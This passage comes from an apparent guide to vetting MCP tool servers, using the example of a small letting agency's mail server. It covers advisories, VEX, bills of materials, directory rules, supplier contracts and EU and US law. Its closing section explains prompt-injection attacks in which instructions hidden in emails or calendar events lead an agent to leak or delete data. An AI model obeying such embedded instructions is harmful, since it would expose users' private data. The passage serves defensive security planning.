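The same two companies disagreed again in September. Muncaster describes a test in which a malicious server asked to read a harmless file and the user chose "always allow". The server then obtained a file that typically holds passwords and keys, without another prompt. Anthropic replied that this was the documented behaviour. A deployer who searched for advisories would find neither this risk nor the one in the kits. The Model Context Protocol project publishes a list of intentional behaviours that it does not accept as vulnerabilities, and deployers should read it alongside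 the advisories.

### Advisories that software can read

A deployer with dozens of servers also has to check every component inside them, which is too much to do by reading advisories one by one. The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) is a standard format that puts an advisory's details, such as the product and the vulnerability, in fixed fields so software can compare them with an inventory.

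Automatic comparison produces many matches, most of them irrelevant. A server may contain a faulty library without using the faulty part. In *Execution-Bound Advisory Automation for Agentic AI*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that about 95% of the vulnerabilities in a product's components cannot be exploited in that product. They recall that security staff spent a lot of time on a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library, and in many cases found that it could not be exploited on their systems.

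The Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), created in 2021, lets a supplier tell all its customers at once whether a known vulnerability affects a particular product. Suppliers can publish VEX statements in CSAF format. If a library inside Quillmail had a flaw, Quillmail's publisher could issue a VEX statement to tell customers whether the flaw affects Quillmail.

| Part of the statement | Content |
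|---|---|
| Product | `quillmail-mcp`, version 1.4.2 |
| Vulnerability | The CVE number of the flaw in the library |
| Status | Not affected |
| Reason | Quillmail never calls the faulty function |

VEX covers only vulnerabilities that already have an identifier, so it would not have helped with a flaw described only in a GitHub issue. The supplier also has a reason to prefer the status "not affected", since the alternative is to write a fix.

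Radanliev and colleagues propose generating these statements from an agent system's observed behaviour instead. Their software combines a list of components, including models, prompts and tool connections, with a record of what the system did during a run. It marks a vulnerability as affecting the system only if a listed component has the flaw and the run met every condition for an attack, such as an open network connection or sufficient privileges. It then signs the statement, and anyone with the recorded environment can replay the run and get the same result.

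They tested this on about 10,000 component entries, 62% from real software and the rest generated. They measured the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. A version that added machine learning scored 0.93, with a precision of 0.96, compared with 0.78 and 0.71 for simply matching components to CVE numbers. Among the components specific to AI, 31% changed status once the software took their behaviour into account.

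These scores measure agreement with the researchers' own rules, not how often the statements are correct. The researchers used the rules' output as the right answer because they had no independent record of which flaws were exploitable. The machine-learning version scored 0.93, so it mostly agreed with the rules. Simple matching was at a disadvantage because it had no access to the behaviour the rules depend on. A panel of 12 specialists reviewed 250 of the advisories, and their strong agreement with one another is better evidence that the classifications were at least plausible.

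A deployer should worry more about how the rules treat missing information. When Radanliev and colleagues removed part of the record, the rules tended to return "not affected", which the researchers call conservative. For a deployer, though, this is the riskier error, because a gap in monitoring would produce a reassuring statement. Agents make the problem worse, because the model may later call a tool it did not use during the recorded run. A deployer that uses such software should have it report "unknown" whenever the evidence is incomplete.

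### What the search finds about Quillmail

Norvane's technician searches GitHub's advisories and the National Vulnerability Database for `quillmail-mcp` and finds nothing. The repository's issues contain no security reports either. Because the server is so little known, the most likely explanation is that nobody has looked for vulnerabilities in it.

The technician learns more from the list of dependencies. Version 1.4.2 includes a library for reading HTML email, and an advisory describes a flaw in that version of the library. Quillmail's publisher has issued no VEX statement, so the technician searches the code and finds that Quillmail never calls the faulty function. The technician records the CVE number, the two versions and the reason for considering the local package unaffected. Norvane cannot tell from the advisory whether the remote server uses the same library, an older one or none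 at all.

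## Writing the information down in a standard record

Norvane's technician now has a build attestation, a tool list, some scanner alerts and a note about a faulty library, each in a different place. A colleague who takes over next year will need to find them all, and the firm's software should be able to compare them with new advisories. The usual record for this is a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a system's components. The established formats describe Quillmail's package well, but they have few fields for what its tools can do to a mailbox.

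### What a software bill of materials lists

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists each component in a program, with its version, its supplier and the other components it depends on. When an advisory appears for a library, a deployer with SBOMs for all its software can search them for every program that contains the affected version. Quillmail's SBOM would include the library that reads HTML email, so Norvane would not have to look for it by hand.

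In July 2026, eighteen government bodies updated their shared list of what every SBOM should contain, in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* reports that the minimum rose from seven fields to 17, with additions including component hashes, digital signatures and a note of how the supplier produced the list. Because the guidance has no test for missing components, an SBOM can have every required field and still omit a component. The guidance applies to all software but creates no legal duty. ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian agency that co-published it, notes that AI systems and cloud services may need further fields.

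### What a package list leaves out

An SBOM describes a program, not what anyone allows it to do. If two firms installed the same version of Quillmail, one for an empty test mailbox and the other for a mailbox full of passport scans, their SBOMs would be identical. They would stay identical if the second firm switched off its approval step.

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, call the missing information "authority", meaning what an agent can access, remember, change and delegate. They point out that a list of dependencies might show that an agent includes a browser library, but not whether the agent can send an email without approval. The publisher of a tool server decides what its tools can do. The deployer decides which account they use, which calls need approval and which other tools the agent has, so neither can write the whole record alone.

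In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan (2026) tested how much the extra fields help. They built a flawed and a hardened version of each of three tool servers, then had a program look for four types of fault using only each server's record. The faults were tool descriptions containing instructions to the model, unrestricted fields for risky values such as a recipient's address, missing logs, and missing checks on the server. Half of the 24 cases had a fault.

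With a plain component list, the program found none of the 12 faults. Adding only the input schemas would not have helped, because a schema can show that a field accepts any text but not that the text determines where private mail goes. With the full record, the program found all 12, but it also raised false alarms in nine of the 12 sound cases.

The component list was bound to score zero because the program's rules rely on fields that such a list lacks. With the full record, the program's F1 score was 0.73, only slightly above the 0.67 it would have scored by flagging every case. The test shows that a reviewer needs the fields missing from the component list to notice such faults, but the program was poor at telling a faulty server from a sound one.

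### What CycloneDX and SPDX can express

The two main standards for bills of materials are CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, a Linux Foundation project. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines CycloneDX 1.7, the adopted version.

CycloneDX has one type of entry for components and another for services that somebody else runs. Quillmail would need both, a component entry for the local package and a service entry for the remote version. Following the example that CycloneDX gives, the service entry might look like this:

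```json
{
  "provider": { "name": "quillmail-dev" },
  "name": "Quillmail (remote)",
  "description": "Search, read and send email",
  "endpoints": ["https://quillmail.cloud.example/mcp"],
  "authenticated": true,
  "x-trust-boundary": true,
  "data": [{ "flow": "bi-directional", "classification": "PII" }]
}
```

The last three lines mean that callers must log in, that data leaves the deployer's control, and that the data is personal and travels both ways. The entry does not show that the server can delete messages. A deployer can add that in custom fields, but other organisations' software can use those fields only if it is written to recognise their names. Version 1.7 also introduced citations, which attribute a fact to its source, so a deployer can separate the publisher's claims from its own findings.

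Version 2.0 of CycloneDX should fill much of the gap. CycloneDX describes separate records for declared and observed behaviour. The declared record covers what an agent may do, which tools it may call and where a person must approve. Each statement would include its evidence, a confidence level and the name of whoever made it, so a supplier's claim that a flaw does not affect its product could appear beside an auditor's finding that it does. CycloneDX also suggests that an agent could write the record of its own observed behaviour, though this would be an unverified claim until someone else checked it.

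CycloneDX announced version 2.0 for fall 2026 and expected Ecma's approval in December. The plans have slipped before. CycloneDX's working draft *Blueprints (ABOM + BOB) Use Cases and Requirements* proposed the behaviour records for version 1.7. OWASP is developing a CycloneDX-based bill of materials for agents, but its *AgBOM with CycloneDX* is marked as a work in progress. A deployer that needs a stable format now should use version 1.7 with custom fields.

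SPDX 3.0 has sets of fields, called profiles, for AI models and datasets. They record details such as where the training data came from, which matters to a company that trains models but not much to a letting agency connecting a mail tool. In 2026 the specification was a draft international standard, ISO/IEC (2026), awaiting a vote.

SPDX 3.1 is closer to what a deployer needs. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists new profiles for safety, services, hardware, supply chains and operations. The services profile covers where a service stores data, which other providers it relies on and whether it has known vulnerabilities. Norvane would like to know all of this about the remote Quillmail. However, SPDX's summary of the profile includes nothing about agents' tools or permissions. The version SPDX (2026) released in January was only a candidate for testing, and some features may change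 before the final release.

### Four research proposals

Four research proposals from 2026 define bills of materials for agents or for the things agents use. Hao and Tan's Semantic MCP-BOM describes a single tool server and, among other things, labels each tool as a source of protected content, a sink through which content can leave, or both. In Quillmail, `read_message` is a source and `send_message` is a sink, so a reviewer can see that a stranger's email might get the agent to forward private messages. The labels show only that this route exists, so the reviewer needs a log of a run to show that data has moved along it.

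Dutta and Moharir's AgentRiskBOM describes a whole agent, including its tools, and refers to existing SBOMs instead of copying them. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents an Agent Skill Bill of Materials (ASBoM), which the SkillFortify program generates. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) offers a template for an Agent Bill of Materials (ABOM), but CycloneDX's working draft uses ABOM to mean an architectural bill of materials.

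| Proposal | Contents | Who could write it | Working software | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic MCP-BOM (Hao and Tan) | Tool descriptions, input schemas, risky parameters, source and sink labels, trust boundaries, validation, logging | Publisher or deployer | Released code | Found 12 of 12 faults, with false alarms in 9 of 12 sound cases |
| AgentRiskBOM (Dutta and Moharir) | Autonomy, tool permissions, credentials, memory, approval steps, logs, links to SBOMs | Mainly the deployer | Schema and command-line tool | Fitted 13 open-source agents; detected 33 of 33 changes to the records |
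| ABOM (Chu) | An agent's components, in a JSON schema | Anyone who fills in the schema | Schema and validator | 12 unit tests released with the software |
| ASBoM (Bhardwaj) | Agent skills, in CycloneDX format | Anyone who runs SkillFortify on a skill | SkillFortify | Tests cover SkillFortify's analysis, which found 250 of 270 malicious skills with no false alarms |

AgentRiskBOM's perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because its software only had to find differences between two records. Dutta and Moharir created those differences by changing fields, for example by removing an approval step or adding a tool. If a publisher changed the code but not its declaration, the two records would match and the software would miss the change. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the method depends on accurate declarations.

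Bhardwaj's program goes further by analysing whether a skill can reach resources beyond those it declares. In a test on 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, it detected 250 of the malicious ones and flagged none of the harmless ones, as calculated from its F1 score of 96.15% and perfect precision. The same approach would be harder to use on tool servers because, as Bhardwaj points out, MCP servers declare the format of their tools' inputs and outputs, not the resources they need. An analyser would therefore have no declared limit to compare with the code.

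Two of the proposals turn the record into a risk score. Hao and Tan calculate

Residual risk = Exposure × (1 − Control coverage)

where exposure is a weighted count of a server's sensitive functions, and control coverage is the share of that exposure protected by measures such as allowlists and logs. Their flawed email server had an exposure of 14 and a coverage of 0.25, so its residual risk was 14 × 0.75 = 10.5. Hardening raised the coverage to 0.70 and reduced the risk to 4.2, although the server could still do everything it did before.

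Hao and Tan chose the weights by hand, and the score did not always match what happened when they attacked the servers. For the document server, hardening cut the residual risk from 15.75 to 5.40, but the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 8.3% to 25.0%. The test was small and used an older model, GPT-4.1-mini. Even so, a deployer should not treat a lower score as evidence that a server is safer in use.

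Dutta and Moharir's scores have a similar weakness. They compared two scoring formulas on the same 13 agents, and the formulas ranked the agents in a broadly similar order (a correlation of 0.73) but put them in the same risk category only 46% of the time. A deployer will learn more from the individual fields than from the scores. Filling in the fields showed, for example, that many of the agents kept too few logs for anyone to reconstruct an incident.

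### Records that a server publishes about itself

A remote server can also publish its own record at a web address, so a host or deployer can read it before connecting. MCP's version is a short file called a server card. To get it, a program requests the server's address with `/server-card` added to the end. Lumar, a company that checks whether websites are ready for AI agents, gives a sample in *MCP server card*. The sample contains a name, a one-line description, a version, and the server's address and connection type.

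Server cards are an optional extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The MCP working group planned to finish the proposal by the end of March 2026, but it became final on 6 October. The extension has been in beta since 27 October. The August draft rejected putting cards at addresses under `/.well-known/`, a part of a website reserved for files that programs expect to find in a fixed place, according to Lumar. The final text permits these addresses but does not recommend them.

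Serra (2026), in *The "mcp" URI Scheme and MCP Server Discovery Mechanism*, proposes a fuller record, called a manifest, at a fixed address, `/.well-known/mcp-server`. The manifest must give the server's name, address, connection type and protocol version. It should also give a description, the login requirements and a "trust class" (public, sandbox, enterprise or regulated). Optional fields include a contact, an expiry date and a preview of the tools. The operator can sign the manifest with a key published in the domain's DNS records.

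Serra's document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. It is an individual submission with no formal standing there. Version 04 was set to expire on 25 September 2026. The IETF considers it inappropriate to cite such drafts except as work in progress. Another draft, *A Well-Known URI Profile for Agent-Callable Commerce Endpoints* (Soden and Walker, 2026), describes looking for a card at `/.well-known/mcp.json`. A deployer who finds nothing at one of these addresses should try the others before concluding that a server has no record.

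Like annotations, a server card or manifest contains only the publisher's claims, so it is useful mainly for spotting contradictions. If Quillmail's card gave version 1.6 while its registry entry gave 1.4.2, Norvane could ask the publisher why they differ. Even a signed manifest that calls a server "regulated" would not show that any regulation applies to it.

### Status and uptake

Only one of these formats, CycloneDX 1.7, is both final and adopted by an independent standards body. Nobody appears to have published a count of the tool servers that come with a bill of materials in any format.

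| Format | Status | Measured use by tool servers |
|---|---|---|
| CycloneDX 1.7 | Ecma standard since December 2025 | No count found |
| CycloneDX 2.0 | Announced for fall 2026, approval expected in December | No count found |
| SPDX 3.0 | Released; draft international standard in 2026 | No count found |
| SPDX 3.1 | Release candidate, January 2026 | No count found |
| MCP server card | Accepted MCP extension, in beta | No count of cards in the final format found |
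| Serra's manifest | Individual Internet-Draft | No count found |
| OWASP's AgBOM | Work in progress | No count found |
| The four research proposals | Research papers with software | No count found |

CycloneDX reports that more than 300 tools support its format. That number covers software of every kind and counts programs that can use the format, not suppliers who provide a record. CycloneDX also concedes that nobody has yet delivered these records directly to every organisation in a supply chain on a large scale. It is developing a shared interface, the Transparency Exchange API, through which customers could request them.

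Lumar notes that there is "no published measurement of deployment" for server cards. Lumar's page lists GitHub, Stripe and other large companies as adopters, but they have adopted MCP itself, not necessarily the card. sysdesign-wiki cites an April 2026 count by Cloudflare Radar, an internet measurement service. That count combined server cards with another type of record and came six months before the card's format was final.

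A lack of software may be holding back the AI formats. Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues (2026) say in *AIGen* that few practical tools exist for generating SPDX's AI records. They built one and tried it on eight open-source projects, where they rated 91% of the 124 fields it produced as perfect or good. The tool was most reliable when it copied facts from structured sources, but it sometimes invented details when it used a language model to summarise code and documentation. Deployers should expect the same from any automatically generated record, and check its summaries more carefully than copied facts such as version numbers.

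Deployers can record some of this information themselves without waiting for publishers. For example, the security company Snyk sells software that updates an application's AI bill of materials to include the MCP servers the application uses. This helps deployers list their servers, but not the components inside a remote server.

### Norvane's record for Quillmail

The technician puts the findings into one record and gives each field one of three labels. "Proved" means Norvane has evidence that does not depend on the publisher's word. "Asserted" means only the publisher vouches for the entry. "Unknown" means nobody at Norvane can tell.

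| Field | Entry | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local package | `quillmail-mcp` 1.4.2, with its hash | Proved | The installed copy |
| Source code | GitHub repository and commit | Proved | Build attestation |
| Publisher's legal name and country | None given | Unknown | The GitHub profile has only a username |
| Mailbox permission | Full control | Proved | The mail provider's login page |
| Tools | Search, read, send, delete | Proved | The code at that commit |
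| `read_message` annotation | Read-only | Asserted | The tool list |
| `read_message` effect | Marks messages as read | Proved | The code at that commit |
| Flaw in the HTML library | Does not affect the local package | Proved | The code never calls the faulty function |
| Other vulnerabilities | No advisories found | Unknown | Perhaps nobody has looked |
| Remote address | An address on a shared cloud domain | Asserted | The registry record |
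| Remote version and components | None given | Unknown | Norvane cannot inspect the server |
| Copies kept by the remote server | None given | Unknown | Norvane cannot inspect the server |

The two rows about `read_message` contradict each other, and the technician keeps both. If the record held only the corrected entry, a later reader would not learn that one of the publisher's annotations was wrong or that the others are worth checking.

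The technician also writes "unknown" instead of leaving a field blank, because a blank could mean that nobody checked, that the question doesn't apply or that there is nothing to report. SPDX has a value called `NoAssertion` for this, and AgentRiskBOM accepts "unknown" and "not applicable" as separate answers.

In CycloneDX 1.7, the package, its hash and its source go in a component entry, and the remote address goes in a service entry. The technician stores the mailbox permission and the tools' effects in custom fields. The record also needs the technician's name and a date, because "no advisories found" applies only to the day of the search.

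More testing could reduce the uncertainty about vulnerabilities in the local package. Norvane needs the publisher to fill in the other unknown fields, so the technician sends questions about them to `quillmail-dev`.

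## Obliging suppliers to disclose: directory rules, contracts and law

Norvane has now written to `quillmail-dev` twice, and nothing so far obliges the publisher to reply. The official registry requires little more of a publisher than control of a name. The makers of the main AI assistants require more before they list a server, a paying customer can require more, and in some cases the law does too.

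### What three directories require

Users of Claude and ChatGPT can connect servers from a directory run by the assistant's maker. Microsoft is building a similar catalogue, the on-device registry, into Windows, where agents on a PC can find servers. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) introduced it as a public preview, so its criteria may change.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
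| Servers accepted | Remote servers, and local ones only inside a plugin | Remote servers at a public address | Local packages, and remote servers that someone registers by hand |
| Annotations | A title, and the read-only or destructive hint | Explicit true or false for the read-only, destructive and open-world hints | Not among the listed criteria |
| Privacy statement | Data collection, use and retention | Types of data, purposes, recipients, retention and user controls | Not among the listed criteria |
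| Identity | Verified contact, and control of the addresses the server uses | Verified person or business | Package signed with a trusted certificate |
| Review | Automatic scan, and for some servers a test of every tool | Automated scans or manual review, then repeated checks of the tool list | Signing, declared capabilities and containment |
| Removal | At any time, for any reason | At any time, for any reason, without notice, but with an appeal | Microsoft can revoke and block malicious software |

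The first two directories reject catch-all tools like the `manage_mail` example, so publishers have to split them into tools they can annotate accurately. Both directories also define `destructiveHint` more broadly than the protocol does. The protocol's schema lets Quillmail's publisher declare `send_message` non-destructive, but OpenAI requires "true" for irreversible sends. Anthropic requires "true" for tools that modify or delete data, which seems to include marking a message as read.

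OpenAI's definition suits a letting agency better, but a publisher may send the same annotations to every host. A deployer should therefore find out which definition the publisher followed before basing a rule on the field. OpenAI enforces its requirements at least sometimes. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer quotes a rejection issued because the annotations did not seem to match the tools' behaviour and the developer name did not match the verified one.

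Quillmail would probably fail both reviews even with perfect annotations. OpenAI does not approve plugins that are mainly unofficial connectors to somebody else's service. Anthropic requires a server to use its publisher's own service or one that the publisher legitimately passes requests to. These rules favour established vendors, but they also mean the publisher of a listed server will often be a company that already holds the customer's data.

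OpenAI also forbids plugins to collect or process government identifiers. If the rule is taken literally, any mail tool that opens a message with a passport scan attached breaks it. Before using a listed mail tool, Norvane should ask the vendor how it handles such messages.

The reviews provide little information about security. Anthropic lists most servers with a "Community" label after an automatic scan, and gives some a "Verified" label after testing their tools. It warns that verification "isn't a security audit" and that the developer can change the tools later. Under its *Remote MCP server review requirements*, OpenAI keeps showing users a changed tool's old definition until the new one passes automated checks. These checks compare definitions, so a publisher can replace the code behind an unchanged definition without another review. A server that moves to a different host needs a new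 plugin and review, whereas in the official registry it can keep its name.

Microsoft relies more on restricting what a server can do. A packaged server runs under a separate account and cannot open the user's files without consent. Its tool list must match the one in its signed package, according to Microsoft's *Register an MCP server from an app with package identity*. But Microsoft notes that users grant file access to the host application, not to a single server. If the office manager lets a calendar server read her documents, every other server used by that application can read them too. In *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025), Microsoft also planned to require security testing of each server's interfaces, but the criteria published six months later do not mention such testing.

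A deployer may not be able to enforce a directory's rules. Under Anthropic's terms, developers promise Anthropic, but not the deployer, that their information is accurate and that they will investigate vulnerability reports with reasonable care. If a listed server's description is false, the deployer can complain and Anthropic can remove the server, but the deployer would need another basis for claiming compensation, such as a contract with the publisher.

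### Questions with checkable answers

Many companies send suppliers a questionnaire before buying. A supplier can answer "yes" to a question such as "Do you follow security best practices?", but nobody can test that answer. A better question requires a name, date, version or document that the deployer can check against other evidence.

| Instead of asking | Ask | Compare the answer with |
|---|---|---|
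| "Are you a reputable company?" | What is your legal name, company number and country? | The public company register |
| "Do you request minimal permissions?" | Which access scope does each tool need, and why? | The login page and, for a local server, the code |
| "Do you fix vulnerabilities quickly?" | When did you receive and fix your last five security reports? | Public advisories and release dates |
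| "Has anyone tested your security?" | Who tested which version, and when? May we read the report? | The tester's own confirmation |
| "Do you know your components?" | Can you send a bill of materials for the version we would use? | The package, if there is one |
| "Do you protect our data?" | Which companies store message contents, where and for how long? | The privacy policy and the list of subcontractors |

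For a remote server, the deployer can check the last answer only against the supplier's other statements. The question is still worth asking because the deployer can write the answer into the contract. If the contract requires the supplier to delete messages after 24 hours and the supplier keeps them for a year, the deployer has a claim for breach. That gives the supplier a reason to answer carefully, although a contract cannot show what the server is doing today.

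### Notice of changes and incidents

The questionnaire describes the supplier on the day it answered, so the contract should also require notice of changes. For a tool server, the important changes are new or altered tools, wider access scopes, a different remote address, a new company handling the data, and a change of owner. Norvane might ask for 30 days' notice of these and the right to leave without penalty. Security fixes should be an exception, because waiting 30 days would leave customers exposed. The supplier can release the fix at once and explain it the same day.

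Version numbers are little help with a remote server, so an incident notice should give the dates when the server was vulnerable, the accounts and types of data involved, and what the logs show about access. The contract should also require the supplier to keep those logs long enough to be useful. A deadline of 24 or 48 hours for the first notice is reasonable if the supplier is allowed to send an incomplete one and add to it later.

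If the server handles personal data on the customer's behalf, European data-protection law already requires some of this disclosure. Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a written contract under which the supplier deletes or returns the data when the service ends and gives the customer the information it needs to verify compliance. Article 33 requires the supplier to report a personal-data breach to the customer without undue delay. The customer then normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The UK has kept equivalent rules. For a small firm whose mailbox contains tenants' documents, these duties are more useful than anything in the AI Act.

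### Why a volunteer may owe nothing

Someone who publishes a tool server for free usually promises its users nothing beyond what is in the licence. Common open-source licences such as the MIT licence provide the software "as is", without any warranty, and disclaim liability as far as the law allows. They don't oblige the author to answer questions, fix faults or announce changes. Answering a company's 200-line questionnaire would take the author days of unpaid work.

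The company can pay the author for support under a contract, in which the author can promise notices and fixes. It can also do the checks itself, since it has the code, or find a commercial supplier. An author's refusal to fill in a form is not evidence that the code is unsafe.

### Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act

Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies a system, model, tool, service, component or process used in it (European Commission, *Article 25*, text as amended in July 2026). The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements.

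Under the Act, a provider is broadly a company that develops an AI system and markets it under its own name. High-risk systems include those for recruitment and credit scoring, listed in Annex III, and some AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and machinery.

Article 25(4) therefore doesn't help Norvane when it uses an assistant to answer tenants. Drafting replies is not on the high-risk list, and any agreement would be between the assistant's provider and the tool's supplier. But if Norvane had the agent search the mailbox for job applications and rank the applicants, it would be changing the intended purpose of a general-purpose system to a high-risk one, which would make Norvane the system's provider under Article 25(1). Norvane would then need written agreements with its suppliers, including the mail server's publisher unless the open-source exception applied.

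The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July and added "AI model" to the list in Article 25(4). It also delays the part of the Act containing Article 25, according to the law firm Steptoe. The law firm Paul, Weiss gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Until then, a provider can ask for such an agreement but cannot rely on Article 25(4) to get one.

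The duty does not cover anyone who makes tools, services or components, other than general-purpose AI models, available to the public under a free and open-source licence. The European Commission's *Recital 89* encourages open-source developers to document their work anyway. The exception depends on the licence rather than the price, and Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that many free web services do not have an open-source licence. A free remote tool server may therefore still fall under the duty. If its operator has published the code under an open-source licence, the exception might cover the code but not the running service, though the text is unclear on this point.

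An agent may not connect to a tool server until the agent is already running. Schnurr notes that the server's operator may not know that a high-risk system is using it, and the system's provider may struggle to get a written agreement. He proposes that the duty should arise only if the supplier already has a direct contract with the provider concerning that system. Suppliers could also exclude high-risk uses in their terms, unless they had knowingly accepted such a use. Without these limits, he argues, rules meant for high-risk systems would spread to ordinary web services.

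Schnurr's concern is reasonable, but his proposal is hard to reconcile with Article 25(4), which requires the parties to make an agreement and does not say that the duty begins only once they have one. Under his reading, a supplier could avoid disclosure by refusing to contract, while the provider would still have to meet all its own obligations. Microsoft and Apple, which both supply software that other companies build into AI systems, were among the organisations that supported or contributed to the project. Schnurr states that the views are his alone, and his proposal has no legal force. A provider that cannot get the agreement would be safer leaving the tool out.

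Schnurr interprets the duty as covering only information that the provider needs for a specific obligation under the Act, even when there is an agreement, and suggests that a provider may ask for more when a tool has more influence on the system's risks. On that basis, a recruiter could ask more about a server that selects which applications the agent reads than about one that supplies the date. Schnurr also suggests that a trusted third party could check secret information, such as internal security procedures, and report the result to the provider.

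### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, whether or not they use AI. As adopted, it has two main starting dates.

| From | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to the authorities, and inform affected users |
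| 11 December 2027 | Keep a machine-readable bill of materials, provide security updates, publish details of fixed vulnerabilities and give a contact for reports |

The manufacturer has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The duty to report also covers products that were already on the market. It applies only when an attacker has used the vulnerability, so a researcher's private report, such as Padilla's, does not trigger it by itself.

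The bill of materials must cover at least the product's top-level dependencies, meaning the components it uses directly. Manufacturers must show it to the authorities on request but don't have to give it to customers, so a deployer that wants a copy should require one in the contract.

The Act covers remote processing only if the manufacturer designed it, or had it designed under its responsibility, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. If a company sells a local mail package that sends each search to the company's own machines, those machines count as part of the product. A remote tool server that customers simply reach at a web address is probably outside the Act, because it supports no product. Large cloud providers have separate security duties under the EU's NIS 2 Directive, but many small operators do not. The Act also excludes open-source software that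 its author does not supply as part of a commercial activity.

### US federal purchasing

The US government has used its purchasing power instead of a general law. In 2022 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-22-18, which told federal agencies to obtain a signed statement from each software producer that it followed specified secure development practices. Agencies could also ask for a bill of materials.

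The office withdrew that requirement in January 2026 with memorandum M-26-05, and each agency now decides what evidence it needs. Agencies may still use the common attestation form, and may require suppliers by contract to provide a bill of materials on request. A company selling a tool server to two agencies could therefore face different demands from each. None of this gives a private buyer any rights, but a supplier that has prepared these documents for an agency can easily send copies to other customers, so it is worth asking for them.

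### Three suppliers of a mail server

Norvane could get a mail server from the large company that hosts its mailbox, from a start-up that charges a subscription for a remote server, or from a volunteer like `quillmail-dev`. The rules would apply to these suppliers as follows.

| | Large mail company | Start-up with a remote server | Volunteer with a local package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directory listing | Likely to qualify, as it owns the mail service | Needs the mail company's permission, and OpenAI may still refuse it as an unofficial connector | Same problem, and both Anthropic and OpenAI want a remote server or a plugin |
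| Contract | Standard terms, with little room for a small customer to negotiate | Often negotiable | Only the licence, unless Norvane pays for support |
| GDPR contract | Required | Required | Not required if the author receives no data |
| AI Act, Article 25(4), for a high-risk use | Written agreement | Written agreement, even if the service is free | Exempt under an open-source licence |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Covers software it sells and the remote processing that software needs | Probably does not apply | Does not apply without commercial activity |

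Norvane can expect the most documents from the large company, but it will have to accept them as written. The start-up may agree to answer every question and give 30 days' notice of changes, though a promise from a company with four employees and no insurance may be worth little after a serious breach. The volunteer owes Norvane the least, but the volunteer's local package is the only one of the three products whose code the technician can read.

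`quillmail-dev` replies after nine days. Quillmail is one person's spare-time project, and its author won't complete a questionnaire or sign a contract. The remote version is a demonstration on a free hosting plan and runs whatever code was newest when the author last restarted it. Norvane cannot lawfully send tenants' mail through the remote version without a GDPR contract. The local package has no read-only mode, but the author offers to add one if Norvane's technician writes the code.

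## Deciding what a server may do

Norvane now has to decide whether its agent may use Quillmail. It can refuse the server, admit it with fewer tools, admit it with approval steps before certain calls, or let the agent use it freely. A deployer should consider the options in this order so that it doesn't design an approval step for a tool it is going to remove.

| Choice | Reasons to make it | Facts to check | If a fact is missing |
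|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The publisher has been dishonest, an unfixed flaw exposes the deployer's data, or the law forbids the arrangement | Origin, known vulnerabilities, contract terms | Refuse a remote server that would receive sensitive data; read the code of a local one and isolate it |
| Admit with fewer tools | The job does not need every tool | Tool list, access scopes, actual effects | Remove any tool whose effects nobody can establish |
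| Admit with approval steps | The job needs a tool that can send data out or do something irreversible | What each call changes, who receives the data, whether anyone can undo it | Assume the worst and require approval |
| Admit freely | A mistaken call would do little harm | All of the above, and the agent's other tools | Choose a stricter option |

A deployer that accepts a server can set permissions for each tool separately. An agent might search a mailbox freely but need approval for every message it sends.

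A deployer should assume the unfavourable answer to any open question, unless it can find the answer itself or set a limit that makes the question irrelevant. For example, Norvane doesn't know who `quillmail-dev` is. That alone would rule out the remote version, because the firm would be giving tenants' mail to somebody it can't name. It matters less for the local package, because the technician has read the code and can stop the program from contacting anyone except the mail provider.

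An approval step helps only if the person can see what the call will do. For `send_message`, the person needs to see the recipient and the full text. In March 2026, Model Context Protocol reported that no client showed a tool's annotations in its approval prompts. A deployer should therefore look at the prompt on a test account before relying on it.

### Why a server cannot be judged alone

A tool's risk depends on what else the agent can do. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to outside content and a way to send information out. Norvane's mailbox meets all three by itself. The attack works because a model cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from instructions hidden in an email or web page.

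Removing any one condition prevents this kind of theft. Without outside content, the attacker cannot instruct the agent. Without private data, there is nothing to steal, and without a way to send information out, the agent cannot pass the data to the attacker. Other attacks do not need all three conditions. For example, a malicious email could get an agent to delete a mailbox even if the agent cannot send anything.

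The three conditions often come from different servers. *Model Context Protocol* describes a demonstration in which researchers put instructions in a Google Calendar event. The agent read the event through a calendar server, and a separate tool for running code on the user's machine met the remaining conditions.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) counted these capabilities across 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers. A language model picked out 5,666 tools that might have at least one, and further testing confirmed 1,062.

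| Capability | Tools | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in outside content | 487 | 128 |
| Reaches private data | 406 | 155 |
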